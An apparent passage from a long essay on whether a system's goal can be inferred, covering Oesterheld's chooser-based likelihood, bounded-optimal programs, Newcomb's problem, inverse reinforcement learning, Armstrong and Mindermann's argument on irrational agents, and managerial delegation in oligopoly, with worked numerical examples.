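This calculation treats the chain as part of the structure. We could instead treat only the animal as the structure and the chain as part of its surroundings. The result then depends on whether the chooser knows about the chain. A chooser who knows about it still has no reason to pick the animal, but one who knows how the animal works and not where it will end up has a good reason, since in many places an animal that walks towards water gets to drink.

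The same restriction on what the chooser knows would help with the pebble. Someone who knew the pebbles but not the slope would have no reason to prefer this one, because on most slopes it does no more than the others. So a chooser who understands the structure but not its surroundings gives a sensible answer in both cases. This restriction also fits the idea of trying an odd organism in different environments. But Oesterheld's formula doesn't specify what the chooser knows about the rest of the world, and his utility functions apply to the whole history of the world in which the structure exists.

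Supposing that the chooser doesn't know the surroundings would not help with an animal that is completely paralysed, because it won't drink wherever one puts it. Oesterheld later suggests looking at the algorithm that an organism implements rather than at its whole physical configuration, and this might help. The paralysed animal's brain may still carry out the steps that would lead a healthy animal to water, and a chooser picking an algorithm to run in some working body could have good reason to pick this one. Oesterheld doesn't work out such a case.

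### Designers who choose programs

A chooser who doesn't know the surroundings still needs some idea of which are likely. Russell and Subramanian (1995) had already given a designer that kind of knowledge, for a different purpose. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, they wanted a standard of good design that real machines could meet. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, but working out that action takes time, and in most environments the chance to act passes before the agent finishes. They therefore asked which program is best for a given machine, because actions come from programs and designers control the programs.

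For a machine *M*, a program *l* and a set of possible environments, they define the value of the program as

*V*(*l*, *M*) = Σ*_E* *p*(*E*) × *U*(the history that *l* produces when it runs on *M* in *E*)

Here *p*(*E*) is the probability that the designer assigns to the environment *E*, and *U* is a utility function over histories. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the machine can run has a higher value. The paper's example is a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, one for each way of setting its roughly 67 million binary digits. Far fewer of these play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament rules. A program that searched every line of play to the end would choose excellent moves, but it would lose on time.

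Russell and Subramanian describe *U* as external to both the agent and its environment. It defines the designer's problem, and a program may represent it explicitly but doesn't have to. Their other example is a machine that reads addresses on letters and sends each letter to a bin. The designer wants accurate sorting with few rejected letters and no jams, but the best program for this purpose need not contain any statement of that purpose.

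In this theory, the designer chooses from a definite set of programs, those the machine can run, and knows the distribution over environments. The designer is perfectly reliable, since only the best program counts as bounded-optimal. To work backwards from the program to the goal, as Oesterheld would, we would need to allow for mistakes and know what the designer expected. Suppose three sorting rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the best choice is the 5-second rule, and if it arrives after 8 seconds, the best is the 7-second rule. Someone who found the 5-second rule and wrongly believed that the designer had 8 seconds might conclude that accurate sorting was not the goal.

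The computer scientist Das supports bounded optimality as a goal for agent design but raises two difficulties. It is not obvious which set of problems the designer should expect the agent to face, and even when the set is given, finding the best program is usually intractable. We saw the first difficulty with the animal and the pebble, where a different idea of the likely surroundings could change which structure is best. The second affects the chooser's reliability, since real designers can rarely find the best program. A chooser who finds it nine times out of ten would need abilities that no real designer has.

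### A chooser inside the world

Russell and Subramanian keep the agent separate from its environment. Orseau and Ring (2012) remove that separation in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, where the environment computes the agent and can modify or destroy it. Oesterheld cites their work as closely related to his likelihood.

They write π₁ for the agent's initial program and πₜ for what has become of it at step *t*. The value of a sequence of such states is

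*V*(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × *u*(π₁…πₜ) + *V*(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum covers every possible next state πₜ. The function ρ is our best model of the universe and gives the probability of each state. The utility function *u* scores the sequence so far, and the weights γₜ, which add up to 1 over all steps, determine how much each step counts. At each step, the formula adds the utility of that step to the value of everything that may follow. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among all those no longer than the number of binary digits the programmers are ready to write.

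Orseau and Ring give an example in the Game of Life. The agent begins as a square of cells, and the cells around it can be in any state. The utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside the agent, its "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, may come from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to survive longest. If the square is large enough, it may have to detect gliders and react to them in sophisticated ways.

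Orseau and Ring point out, as Russell and Subramanian did for their programs, that the utility function need not be represented in the agent, so the function doesn't show that such a square wants to survive. Success alone wouldn't show that the agent does anything clever, either. If no gliders ever came, a heart consisting of a two-by-two block of live cells would last forever and get the highest possible score without effort, like the pebble, because such a block never changes unless something disturbs it.

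The authors say that only the processes that define the initial program, such as programmers, exercise "genuine choice", because the environment computes everything the agent does once the program is running. They add that the programmers are part of the environment too, so the agent ultimately results from the environment's initial conditions. This seems to weaken the support that their first claim gives to the chooser reading, because if being computed by the environment means that the agent doesn't really choose, it is hard to see why the programmers do.

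They also mention, but don't try to answer, a question close to Oesterheld's: if some set of bits implements an intelligent agent, which environments would most probably have generated it? This question again shows that a data-generating process need not include a goal. The hypotheses would be whole environments, only some of which contain programmers.

Russell and Subramanian, like Orseau and Ring, take the utility function as given and look for the best program, whereas Oesterheld takes the structure as given and looks for the utility function. Both approaches show that we can judge a program by a goal it doesn't contain, but neither determines what goal a program has once we have found it. Orseau and Ring list the utility function among the things that might define the agent's identity, but they don't settle the question.

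### Choosing in the middle of a history

Orseau and Ring's programmers choose the agent before it interacts with its environment, but Oesterheld's chooser picks a structure at step *i*, when the world may already have a long past. We then have to decide whether a different choice would imply a different past, and decision theorists disagree about how to treat such cases.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) asks you to imagine a being that has often predicted people's choices and, as far as you know, has never been wrong about yours. There are two boxes, the first of which contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the being predicted that you would take only the second box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The being has already made its prediction and filled the boxes.

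According to *evidential decision theory*, you should weight each possible payoff by its probability given that you perform the act. If the being is right 90 per cent of the time, taking only the second box has an expected payoff of 900,000 dollars, compared with 101,000 for taking both, so you should take only the second box. According to *causal decision theory*, you should consider only what your act brings about. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* describes this as imagining the world exactly as it is up to your act, changing only the act, and letting time run forward. The second box then has the same contents whatever you do, so taking both boxes always gives you 1,000 dollars more.

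The same choice can therefore be evidence for or against a goal. Suppose somebody takes only the second box, and we had thought they were equally likely to want money or be indifferent to it. An indifferent person takes only the second box half the time. If people who want money follow evidential decision theory and act on it 90 per cent of the time, the probability that this person wants money rises to 64 per cent. If they follow causal decision theory just as reliably, they take only the second box 10 per cent of the time, and the probability falls to 17 per cent.

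A cellular automaton can contain a similar problem without any predictor. In the ring of six cells, an even number of the first, third and fifth cells are 1 at every step after step 0. Each of these cells becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ, and their neighbours are the three possible pairs of the second, fourth and sixth cells. Among any three cells, either no pairs differ or exactly two do. So if the third cell is 1 at step 1, exactly one of the first and fifth cells is also 1, and the sixth cell, which lies between them, must be 1 at step 2. If the third cell is 0 at step 1, the first and fifth cells are equal, and the sixth must be 0 at step 2.

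Suppose that a chooser picks a structure for the second, third and fourth cells at step 1 and wants the sixth cell to be 1 at step 2. None of the three cells is next to the sixth, so they can't affect it by then. A causal chooser has no reason to prefer any of the eight possible structures, so 101 has a likelihood of one in eight, the same as under indifference. An evidential chooser prefers the four structures with a 1 in the middle. If this chooser picks one of those 90 per cent of the time, 101 has a likelihood of 2.5 per cent. Finding 101 is then evidence against the goal, whereas with a causal chooser it is not evidence either way.

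The causal chooser also has to imagine that the laws of this world are broken. With 111 in place of 101 and the other three cells unchanged, the state at step 1 would be 011100. It has a single 1 among the first, third and fifth cells, so no earlier state could have led to it. The evidential chooser avoids this by considering only histories that obey the rule, but in those histories a different structure at step 1 always goes with a different state at step 0.

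For a thermostat or a pair of scissors, the two theories would usually recommend the same choice, so the likelihood would hardly depend on which one the chooser follows. But Oesterheld's sum covers every set of cells in a deterministic world, where distant cells can be correlated just because they share a past. The choice of theory can change the likelihood in such cases, which supports his remark that specifying the likelihood seems to require settling the dispute about rational choice.

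## Can a system's goal be inferred from its behaviour alone?

The main alternative to Oesterheld's calculation is to take the system as given and ask which utility function explains its behaviour, as an observer might with the Roomba that stayed at six dirty patches in a row. The answer therefore seems to be about the system itself. Computer scientists have worked on this method since the late 1990s, mostly because they want machines to learn tasks by watching people.

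### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward at each step and learns to act to get more of it. A *reward function* assigns these numbers to states of the environment, or to actions in those states. Adding up the rewards over a whole course of events, usually with later rewards counting for less, gives a utility function over histories. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer knows what the system does in various circumstances, what it senses and how its environment works, and tries to infer the reward function.

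Ng and Russell (2000) gave early algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They thought the method could help machines learn from experts, and could also find the reward function that a natural system, such as an animal, optimizes. But they assumed that the system behaves optimally. Ramachandran and Amir allowed for mistakes in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). In their model, the probability that the system takes action *a* in state *s*, if its reward function is *R*, is

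P(*a* | *s*, *R*) = exp(α *Q*\*(*s*, *a*, *R*)) / *Z*

*Q*\* is the total reward the system can expect if it takes this action now and acts optimally afterwards. *Z* makes the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1. α measures how reliably the system picks good actions. If α is 0, it picks at random, and as α grows, it comes closer to always picking the best action. People call such a system *noisily rational*.

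Suppose a dirt-seeking robot gains 1 more from staying at a dirty patch than from moving on. It stays 73 per cent of the time if α is 1, and 99 per cent of the time if α is 5. The earlier assumption of 90 per cent corresponds to an α of about 2.2. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed actions gives the likelihood of the whole behaviour, which Bayes' theorem turns into a posterior over reward functions.

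Ramachandran and Amir wanted a posterior over reward functions because the evidence rarely points to just one. In their example, a system keeps returning to a state where its usual action leaves it there 40 per cent of the time and takes it to each of two other states 30 per cent of the time. The reward might be in any of the three. In simulations with between 10 and 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, even though some of the simulated agents had not finished learning and the others looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Both kinds of agent were still trying to get the rewards that the experimenters had assigned them, so the simulations show that the method works when its assumption of approximate rationality is true.

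### Agents and devices

Inverse reinforcement learning will find a reward function for a falling stone as easily as for a mouse. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, therefore first ask whether a goal is a good explanation of a system's behaviour at all. They describe a system either as a *device*, by stating which outputs it gives for which inputs, or as an *agent*, by stating the function it optimises and working out its behaviour from that.

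If we say that a stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it falls in a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. One part of the Go program AlphaGo proposes moves without searching ahead. It only reacts to the board, but describing its reactions takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

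The calculation needs a likelihood for each kind of description. For devices, the authors take a large set of input-output rules and average the probabilities that these rules give to the observed outputs, weighting each rule by its prior. They call this average a mixture, *M_d*. For agents, they take a set of goals and work out the best actions for each one. They suppose that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and a different action with probability ε. Averaging over all values of ε and over all the goals gives a second mixture, *M_g*. Each mixture gets a prior of one half, so the halves cancel:

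P(agent | trajectory) = *M_g*(trajectory) / (*M_g*(trajectory) + *M_d*(trajectory))

Averaging over the error rate ε means nobody has to decide in advance how rational the agent is. Suppose a system makes 20 moves, each with four options, exactly one of which is best for a certain goal. If it always makes the best move, the likelihood under that goal is 1/21. A single mistake lowers the likelihood to 1/1,260, because the mistake could have come at any of the 20 moves and been any of three wrong options. This counts heavily against the goal but doesn't rule it out.

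The experiments tested the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's only possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device could react to its last move and to whatever was in front of it, which allows more than 10^14 deterministic rules. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood, so a lower number means a better prediction.

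| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | under 0.01% |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | under 0.01% |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | over 99.99% |
| Changed course midway and went to the green balloon | 64.49 | 30.30 | over 99.99% |
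| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

For the magenta balloon, the likelihood is exp(−11.31) (about 12 in a million) under the agent mixture and exp(−18.16) (about 13 in a billion) under the device mixture. The first is about 940 times the second, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 940/941, or 99.9 per cent.

The result for the green balloon depends on letting agents switch goals. In that version of the mixture, the agent may switch at each step, with a probability that shrinks over time. Without switching, the agent's number rises from 30.30 to 92.14, and the same trajectory looks like a device's.

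These probabilities depend on the available descriptions. The method could not have classified the triangle that turned at walls as an agent that wants to avoid walls, because avoiding walls wasn't on the list of goals. The method gave the random walk a 92 per cent probability of being a device, although both mixtures predicted it slightly worse than pure guessing, which would score 138.6. Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective and accept that it depends on the observer's background knowledge.

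They also consider giving every computable device a prior that depends on the length of its description. A device can then imitate any agent by including a program that interprets goals, which lengthens its description by a fixed amount, so everything may look like a device. If the prior also penalises slow computation, everything may instead look like an agent, so they suggest reducing the agents' prior to compensate. Unless there is an independent reason for the size of this reduction, the observer partly chooses the boundary between agents and devices.

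We can't tell whose goal it is, even from a probability of 99.9 per cent. The experimenter can dictate the triangle's moves in the simulator, and a triangle steered to the magenta balloon follows the same trajectory as one that plans its own route there. Both would therefore get the same score as agents.

### Many utility functions for one behaviour

Even if we know that a system is an agent, its behaviour may fit many utility functions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a function that assigns 0 to every history makes every behaviour optimal. Any behaviour is also optimal for the function the Roomba's owner objected to, which assigns 1 to whatever the robot does and 0 to everything else.

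Ng and Russell responded by adding a criterion. Among the functions that fit the observed behaviour, their algorithm looks for the one under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This excludes the zero function, under which all behaviours score the same. The criterion gives a way to pick one function, but we have no guarantee that it matches the system's own goal.

Noisy rationality also excludes the zero function in most cases, and for a better reason. A noisily rational robot that cared about nothing would stay at a dirty patch half the time, so a robot that stays 90 per cent of the time must care about something. If we know α, we can also infer how much it cares from how often it makes mistakes. Doubling every reward and halving α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so without knowing α we can't distinguish a strong desire in an unreliable system from a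 weak desire in a reliable one.

A subtler ambiguity remains even if we know α. Suppose a robot can go from its dock to the kitchen through the hall, by turning left, or through the study, by turning right, and has no preference between them. Now subtract 5 from the reward for turning left at the dock and add 5 to the reward for whatever it does in the hall. The two changes cancel, so both routes still give the same total reward and the robot's behaviour doesn't change. Researchers call this *potential shaping*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general theorem that, with a fixed environment and a fixed discount on later rewards, expert behaviour determines the reward function only up to changes of this kind, however much data there is. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards can also change freely wherever the system never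 goes.

Potential shaping can make a difference to the goal even though the two routes keep the same total. Suppose a builder swaps the two doors, so that turning left now leads to the study. With the altered rewards, the robot loses 5 if it turns left and gains 5 if it turns right, so it prefers the hall by 10 points. With the original rewards, it still has no preference. What the robot will do in the new house therefore depends on which reward function it has, even though both fit everything it did in the old one.

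Ordinary descriptions of goals are ambiguous too. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. The mouse might want this particular piece, any cheese, only the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. Replacing the cheese could test some of these possibilities, but each result would raise a more detailed question. They conclude that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective measure of the system. The example gives some reason to doubt this conclusion, because replacing the cheese with pure protein would have a definite result whichever model the observer preferred. Their argument is more convincing about how precisely to describe the mouse's goal than about whether it has one.

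### One policy, three explanations

The ambiguities described so far arise even when a system pursues its goal well. People forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge risks, so an observer has to work out both what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

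They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every state. The planner includes all of the person's rationality and biases. To make the problem as easy as possible, they suppose that the observer already knows the policy perfectly and only has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy anyway. The policy by itself therefore excludes no reward function at all. A Roomba that always stays at a dirty patch, for example, has at least these explanations:

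| Explanation | Reward for staying | Reward for moving on | What the robot does with the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to clean and is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest |
| It wants not to clean and is perfectly irrational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest |
| It follows a fixed rule and wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Ignores them and stays |

All three explanations predict that the robot stays, and they would go on agreeing however long we watched it. Each gives every observation the same probability, so Bayes' theorem leaves their relative probabilities where they started. If we think beforehand that the robot is nine times as likely to be rational as perfectly irrational, and that it is equally likely to want to clean or not to, then wanting to clean will be nine times as probable as wanting not to. With the opposite assumption about its rationality, we get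 the opposite conclusion about its goal. In the authors' notation, the likelihood of a policy π is

P(π | *R*) = Σ*ₚ* P(π | *R*, *p*) × P(*p*)

and this has no value until somebody supplies P(*p*), the prior over planners.

The consequences could be serious for a machine that tries to help people get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and others, who showed that whatever the machine does, it falls short of the best possible outcome under some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. The person's behaviour can't rule out that reward function, because it doesn't rule out any.

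### Why simplicity does not pick the intended pair

One could argue that wanting to clean is the simpler explanation. Scientists always face many theories that fit the data, and they prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the combined simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that generates both. Oesterheld's formula uses Solomonoff's prior to measure the simplicity of utility functions in the same way.

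They argue first that no pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy, because a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function generates the policy. Second, the fixed rule with no reward is hardly more complex than the policy, since it consists of the policy and a zero. The fixed rule is therefore always close to the simplest explanation. The same is true of a planner that maximises a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does, and of one that minimises a reward of −1 for doing it.

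This is consistent with the AlphaGo example, where "it wants to win" was much shorter than a list of reactions. Suppose the shortest program for a Go player's moves contains the rules of winning and a search for good moves. We can still call the whole program a fixed rule and add a reward of zero. The description is as short as before, but the desire to win is now part of the planner. A preference for simplicity selects a short program for the behaviour, but it doesn't determine which part of that program is the goal.

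Reversing both parts of an explanation also adds very little to its length, only two minus signs. But if those signs took ten binary digits, a Solomonoff prior would make the perfectly irrational explanation about 1,000 times less probable than the rational one, which many people would consider good enough. Which explanation is longer, however, depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic search instruction finds the lowest value, the rational explanation would need the extra digits. Observers who choose a language that searches for the highest value do so because they already expect systems to pursue their goals.

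The argument also leaves open how complex the intended explanation is, meaning the one that matches our own judgements of what somebody wants and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much more complex than the fixed rule, because it would have to include the exact strength of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate and for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that the explanation contains information the behaviour does not. The conjecture seems plausible for human beings, but the intended explanation of a thermostat might be as short as any other, and simplicity would then give no reason to prefer it.

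The paper considers several other measures. Counting the program's running time doesn't help, because the fixed rule runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone doesn't help either, because each unwanted explanation has one part that is almost empty.

### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that we can never know what others want. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour.

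Noisy rationality is the most common assumption of this kind. It excludes the perfectly irrational robot, but it can lead to badly wrong conclusions when someone keeps repeating a mistake. Suppose we are 99 per cent sure that a smoker wants to stop, and then see them accept 20 cigarettes in a row. If people act against their wishes 10 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, the probability of accepting all 20 is 10^−20 for someone who wants to stop and 12 per cent for someone who wants to smoke. We would become practically certain that this person wants to smoke. If we instead assume that half of those who want to stop have a craving that defeats them every time, the same 20 cigarettes slightly raise the probability that this person wants to stop, to 99.8 per cent.

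One could try to learn the biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that this might be possible if the learned planner stays close to an optimal one. The method also assumes that a person has the same bias in many tasks, which the paper calls a very strong assumption. Learning therefore replaces a detailed assumption about rationality with a looser one. This is an improvement because the data can then correct many errors about particular biases, but the data can't show whether people are close to optimal.

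### Looking inside the system

We could have evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice and Bob playing poker. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat Alice's hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and think, from his confidence, that he will. These goals are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

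If we could read the program in Alice's head, we might be able to tell which goal she has. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This evidence is about Alice herself and doesn't depend on who made her. But it helps only if we know that the quantity in her program stands for her chance of winning. A programmer can give a variable any name, and brains don't come with labels for their parts. Steven Byrnes raised this problem in the comments on a forum post by Armstrong, asking whether even a perfect model of a brain would be useless without a further function to extract beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

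Looking inside a system can make its behaviour easier to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural evidence with evidence about an agent's internal representations, so it can compare what the agent does with what it seems to believe as well as with the facts. An agent that walks to an empty cupboard looks aimless until we find that its internal map has food there.

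Ability can similarly mislead an observer. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task, such as building a tower of blocks, with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model does its best, and 0 means it does no better than chance, so a model can score 1 even if it builds the tower badly. The score measures how fully the model pursues a goal the experimenters set, separately from how well it succeeds. They would need another method to discover a goal they hadn't thought of.

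### Watching the system in new surroundings

We could also find out what Alice wants by watching her play when she can see Bob's cards. More generally, observing a system in different environments removes many of the ambiguities. The robot that seemed indifferent between the hall and the study would have revealed its rewards once the builder swapped the doors. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that a learned reward function will carry over to new environments if the environments in the data differ in the right way, even if the exact rewards remain unknown.

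In principle, experiments of this kind can identify the goal completely, as Amin and Singh argued in 2016. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists the requirements: the observer must see everything relevant and be free to design the environments, and the agent must maximise its utility perfectly and carry its goal over perfectly to each new environment. Without the assumption that the agent maximises, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns, because a robot that minimises the negative of a reward function behaves the same in any house as one that maximises the function itself.

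Even when we know an agent's goal and can rely on the agent to pursue it, we may also need to know its beliefs to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to maximise a certain outcome. It has learned exactly how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and outcome. We then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two different causal models fit everything the AI has learned. Under one, treatment 1 succeeds in 80 per cent of these patients and treatment 0 in 20 per cent. Under the other, treatment 1 succeeds in 40 per cent and treatment 0 in 80 per cent. We can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it uses, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

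More encouragingly, Bellot and colleagues use an agent's past behaviour to derive limits on how much it could prefer one decision to another in a new environment. These limits sometimes rule a decision out, which tends to be possible when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. But an observer who also doesn't know the goal would have to consider even more possibilities, since a strange choice may come from an unexpected desire or a false belief.

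*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which one player responds to another's strategy. It notes that watching one fixed pair of strategies may not identify the second player's rewards, and looks instead for rewards that would lead to approximately the same responses. That is enough to predict what the player will do, but it leaves open what the player really wants.

Inferring goals is hard in practice even when the experimenters know the right answers. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the best of four models identified an agent's goal correctly in 14 per cent of cases after seeing a tenth of its path and in 56 per cent after seeing the whole path. Better models or more data might reduce these errors. But the experimenters could count the errors only because they had a list of true goals to compare the answers with, and nobody has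 such a list for an odd organism or a structure in a cellular automaton.

### The chooser's rationality

It may seem that Oesterheld avoids these difficulties by asking about a chooser. But his likelihood has the same gap as Armstrong and Mindermann's. If *c* stands for a way of choosing, it is

P(*str*@*i* | *u*) = Σ*_c* P(*str*@*i* | *u*, *c*) × P(*c*)

In the example with eight structures, a chooser with the distinctive goal picked the observed structure three times out of four. A chooser who wants that goal to fail, but who usually picks whatever serves its own wishes worst, would pick the same structure just as often. Describing the opposite of a utility function takes hardly any more symbols than describing the function itself, so the prior gives both nearly the same probability. The observed structure counts as evidence for the goal only because Oesterheld assumes that the chooser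 is approximately rational, which is also a normative assumption.

He does have one advantage, which is that nobody can be wrong about an imaginary chooser, whereas an observer who misjudges how rational a smoker is will misunderstand what that person wants. We could even use Ramachandran and Amir's formula, with structures in place of actions, and stipulate α, the chooser's degree of rationality.

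But the stipulation concerns the chooser, and Oesterheld wants to know the structure's preferences. Suppose the structure is the smoker with the irresistible craving. A rational chooser who wanted this person not to smoke would have picked a different brain, so the calculation counts the craving as evidence that the person's goal is to smoke. The noisily rational observer made the same mistake about the 20 cigarettes. The calculation might do somewhat better if the chooser doesn't know the surroundings, because a person who wants to stop may throw cigarettes away and smoke less wherever they are hard to buy. But this behaviour would show a wish to stop only if we already assumed that people who throw their cigarettes away are not acting against their own wishes.

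## Can a system have a different goal from the one it was chosen for?

Oesterheld's calculation seems to go wrong about the smoker because the smoker doesn't act on their own wishes. But the system reading and the chooser reading can also disagree when both the system and the chooser are rational. For example, an owner who wants profit can sometimes make the most profit by leaving decisions to a manager who wants something else.

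*Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) begins with the economist Schelling's remark that people use thugs to collect extortion money because a thug's threats are credible. Vickers applies the idea to a market that firm B has to itself and firm A is considering entering. Entry is profitable for A only if B doesn't fight. If A enters, B earns more by accommodating it than by fighting, but B earns most if A stays out.

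Suppose firm B earns 10 if firm A stays out of its market, 4 if A enters and B accommodates it, and 1 if A enters and B fights. If B's manager wants profit, A expects accommodation and enters, and B earns 4. If the manager enjoys driving out competitors and A knows this, A stays out and B earns 10. An owner who wants profit therefore does better with a manager who wants to fight, and neither of them is making a mistake. Because A stays out, the manager never has to fight, so someone who only watched the market wouldn't find out that the manager's goal differs from the owner's.

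### Paying a manager to sell too much

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, work out a case in which the manager's different goal does show in the firm's behavior. Two owners each decide what their manager's pay will depend on. The managers learn about each other's contracts and then choose how much to produce.

Suppose the firms produce *q*₁ and *q*₂ units, and each earns a margin of 12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ on every unit. Firm 1's profit is *q*₁(12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂), which is highest when *q*₁ = (12 − *q*₂)/2. The same holds for firm 2 with the subscripts swapped. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 4 units and earns 4 × 4 = 16.

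Now suppose firm 1's owner openly ties its manager's pay to profit plus 3 for every unit sold. This manager maximises *q*₁(15 − *q*₁ − *q*₂) and chooses *q*₁ = (15 − *q*₂)/2. Firm 2's manager expects firm 1 to produce more and so produces less. Each manager's choice is the best response to the other's when firm 1 produces 6 units and firm 2 produces 3. The margin falls to 3, but firm 1 earns 18.

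The bonus need not make the manager more expensive. Fershtman and Judd assume that the owner adjusts the fixed part of the salary until the manager expects to earn only what they could get elsewhere. Their contracts reward sales revenue rather than units, but the effect is the same. If a unit costs 6 to make and the contract gives equal weight to profit and revenue, the manager ignores half the cost, as if each unit earned a bonus of 3.

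| Firm 1's contract | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Profit plus 3 per unit, known to firm 2's manager | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Profit plus 3 per unit, kept secret | 5.5 | 4 | 13.75 |
| Profit plus 2.4 per unit, and firm 2 offers the same | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.52 |

The third row shows that the owner gains only because firm 2's manager reacts to the contract. If the bonus is secret, firm 2 keeps producing 4 units, and firm 1's manager produces too much.

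In the last row, each owner pays the bonus that is best for them given what the other pays. Both earn less than if neither paid a bonus. But an owner who stopped paying while the other continued would earn only 10.24, so both keep paying.

Fershtman and Judd show that an owner who wants profit may also want a manager who holds sales down, if the firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. That manager charges more, the other firm's manager then charges more too, and both firms earn higher profits than if their managers had maximised profit. A monopolist has no such reason to give the manager a goal that differs from its own, and the difference disappears as the number of competing firms grows.

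An owner who knew demand in advance could get the same result by ordering the manager to produce 6 units. Firm 2 would still respond with 3, and firm 1 would still earn 18. But Fershtman and Judd point out that owners usually don't know demand when they write the contract. Suppose the margin is either 9 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ or 15 − *q*₁ − *q*₂, with equal probability, and only the managers find out which before they choose. A manager with the bonus of 3 produces 5 units in the first case and 7 in the second, and the firm earns 10 or 28, an average of 19. With a fixed order of 6 units, it earns 9 or 27, an average of 18. The owner therefore earns more on average by giving the manager a goal and letting the manager choose the output.

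### Working back from the manager to the owner

The manager in the second row of the table maximises profit plus 3 per unit, while the owner wanted only profit. We can apply Oesterheld's formula to this case by working out what bonus an owner with the manager's goal would have offered.

An owner who values each unit at 3, on top of profit, would offer a bonus of 7.5 per unit. Firm 1 would then produce 9 units and firm 2 would produce 1.5. Firm 1's profit would be 13.5, and the owner would value the 9 units at another 27, for a total of 40.5. With a bonus of 3, the total would be 36, made up of 18 in profit and 18 for the units. The owner's two possible goals therefore lead to different contracts, so we can tell from the contract which goal the owner has.

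Suppose an owner can offer a bonus of 0, 3 or 7.5, and picks the best one for their goal 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. If we start out thinking the two goals are equally likely and then see a bonus of 3, which is the best one for profit, the probability that the owner wanted profit rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89 per cent. This is the right inference about the owner. But Oesterheld equates the chooser's goal with the goal of the thing chosen, so he would have to say that the manager probably wants profit too, even though every decision the manager makes fits profit plus 3 per unit better.

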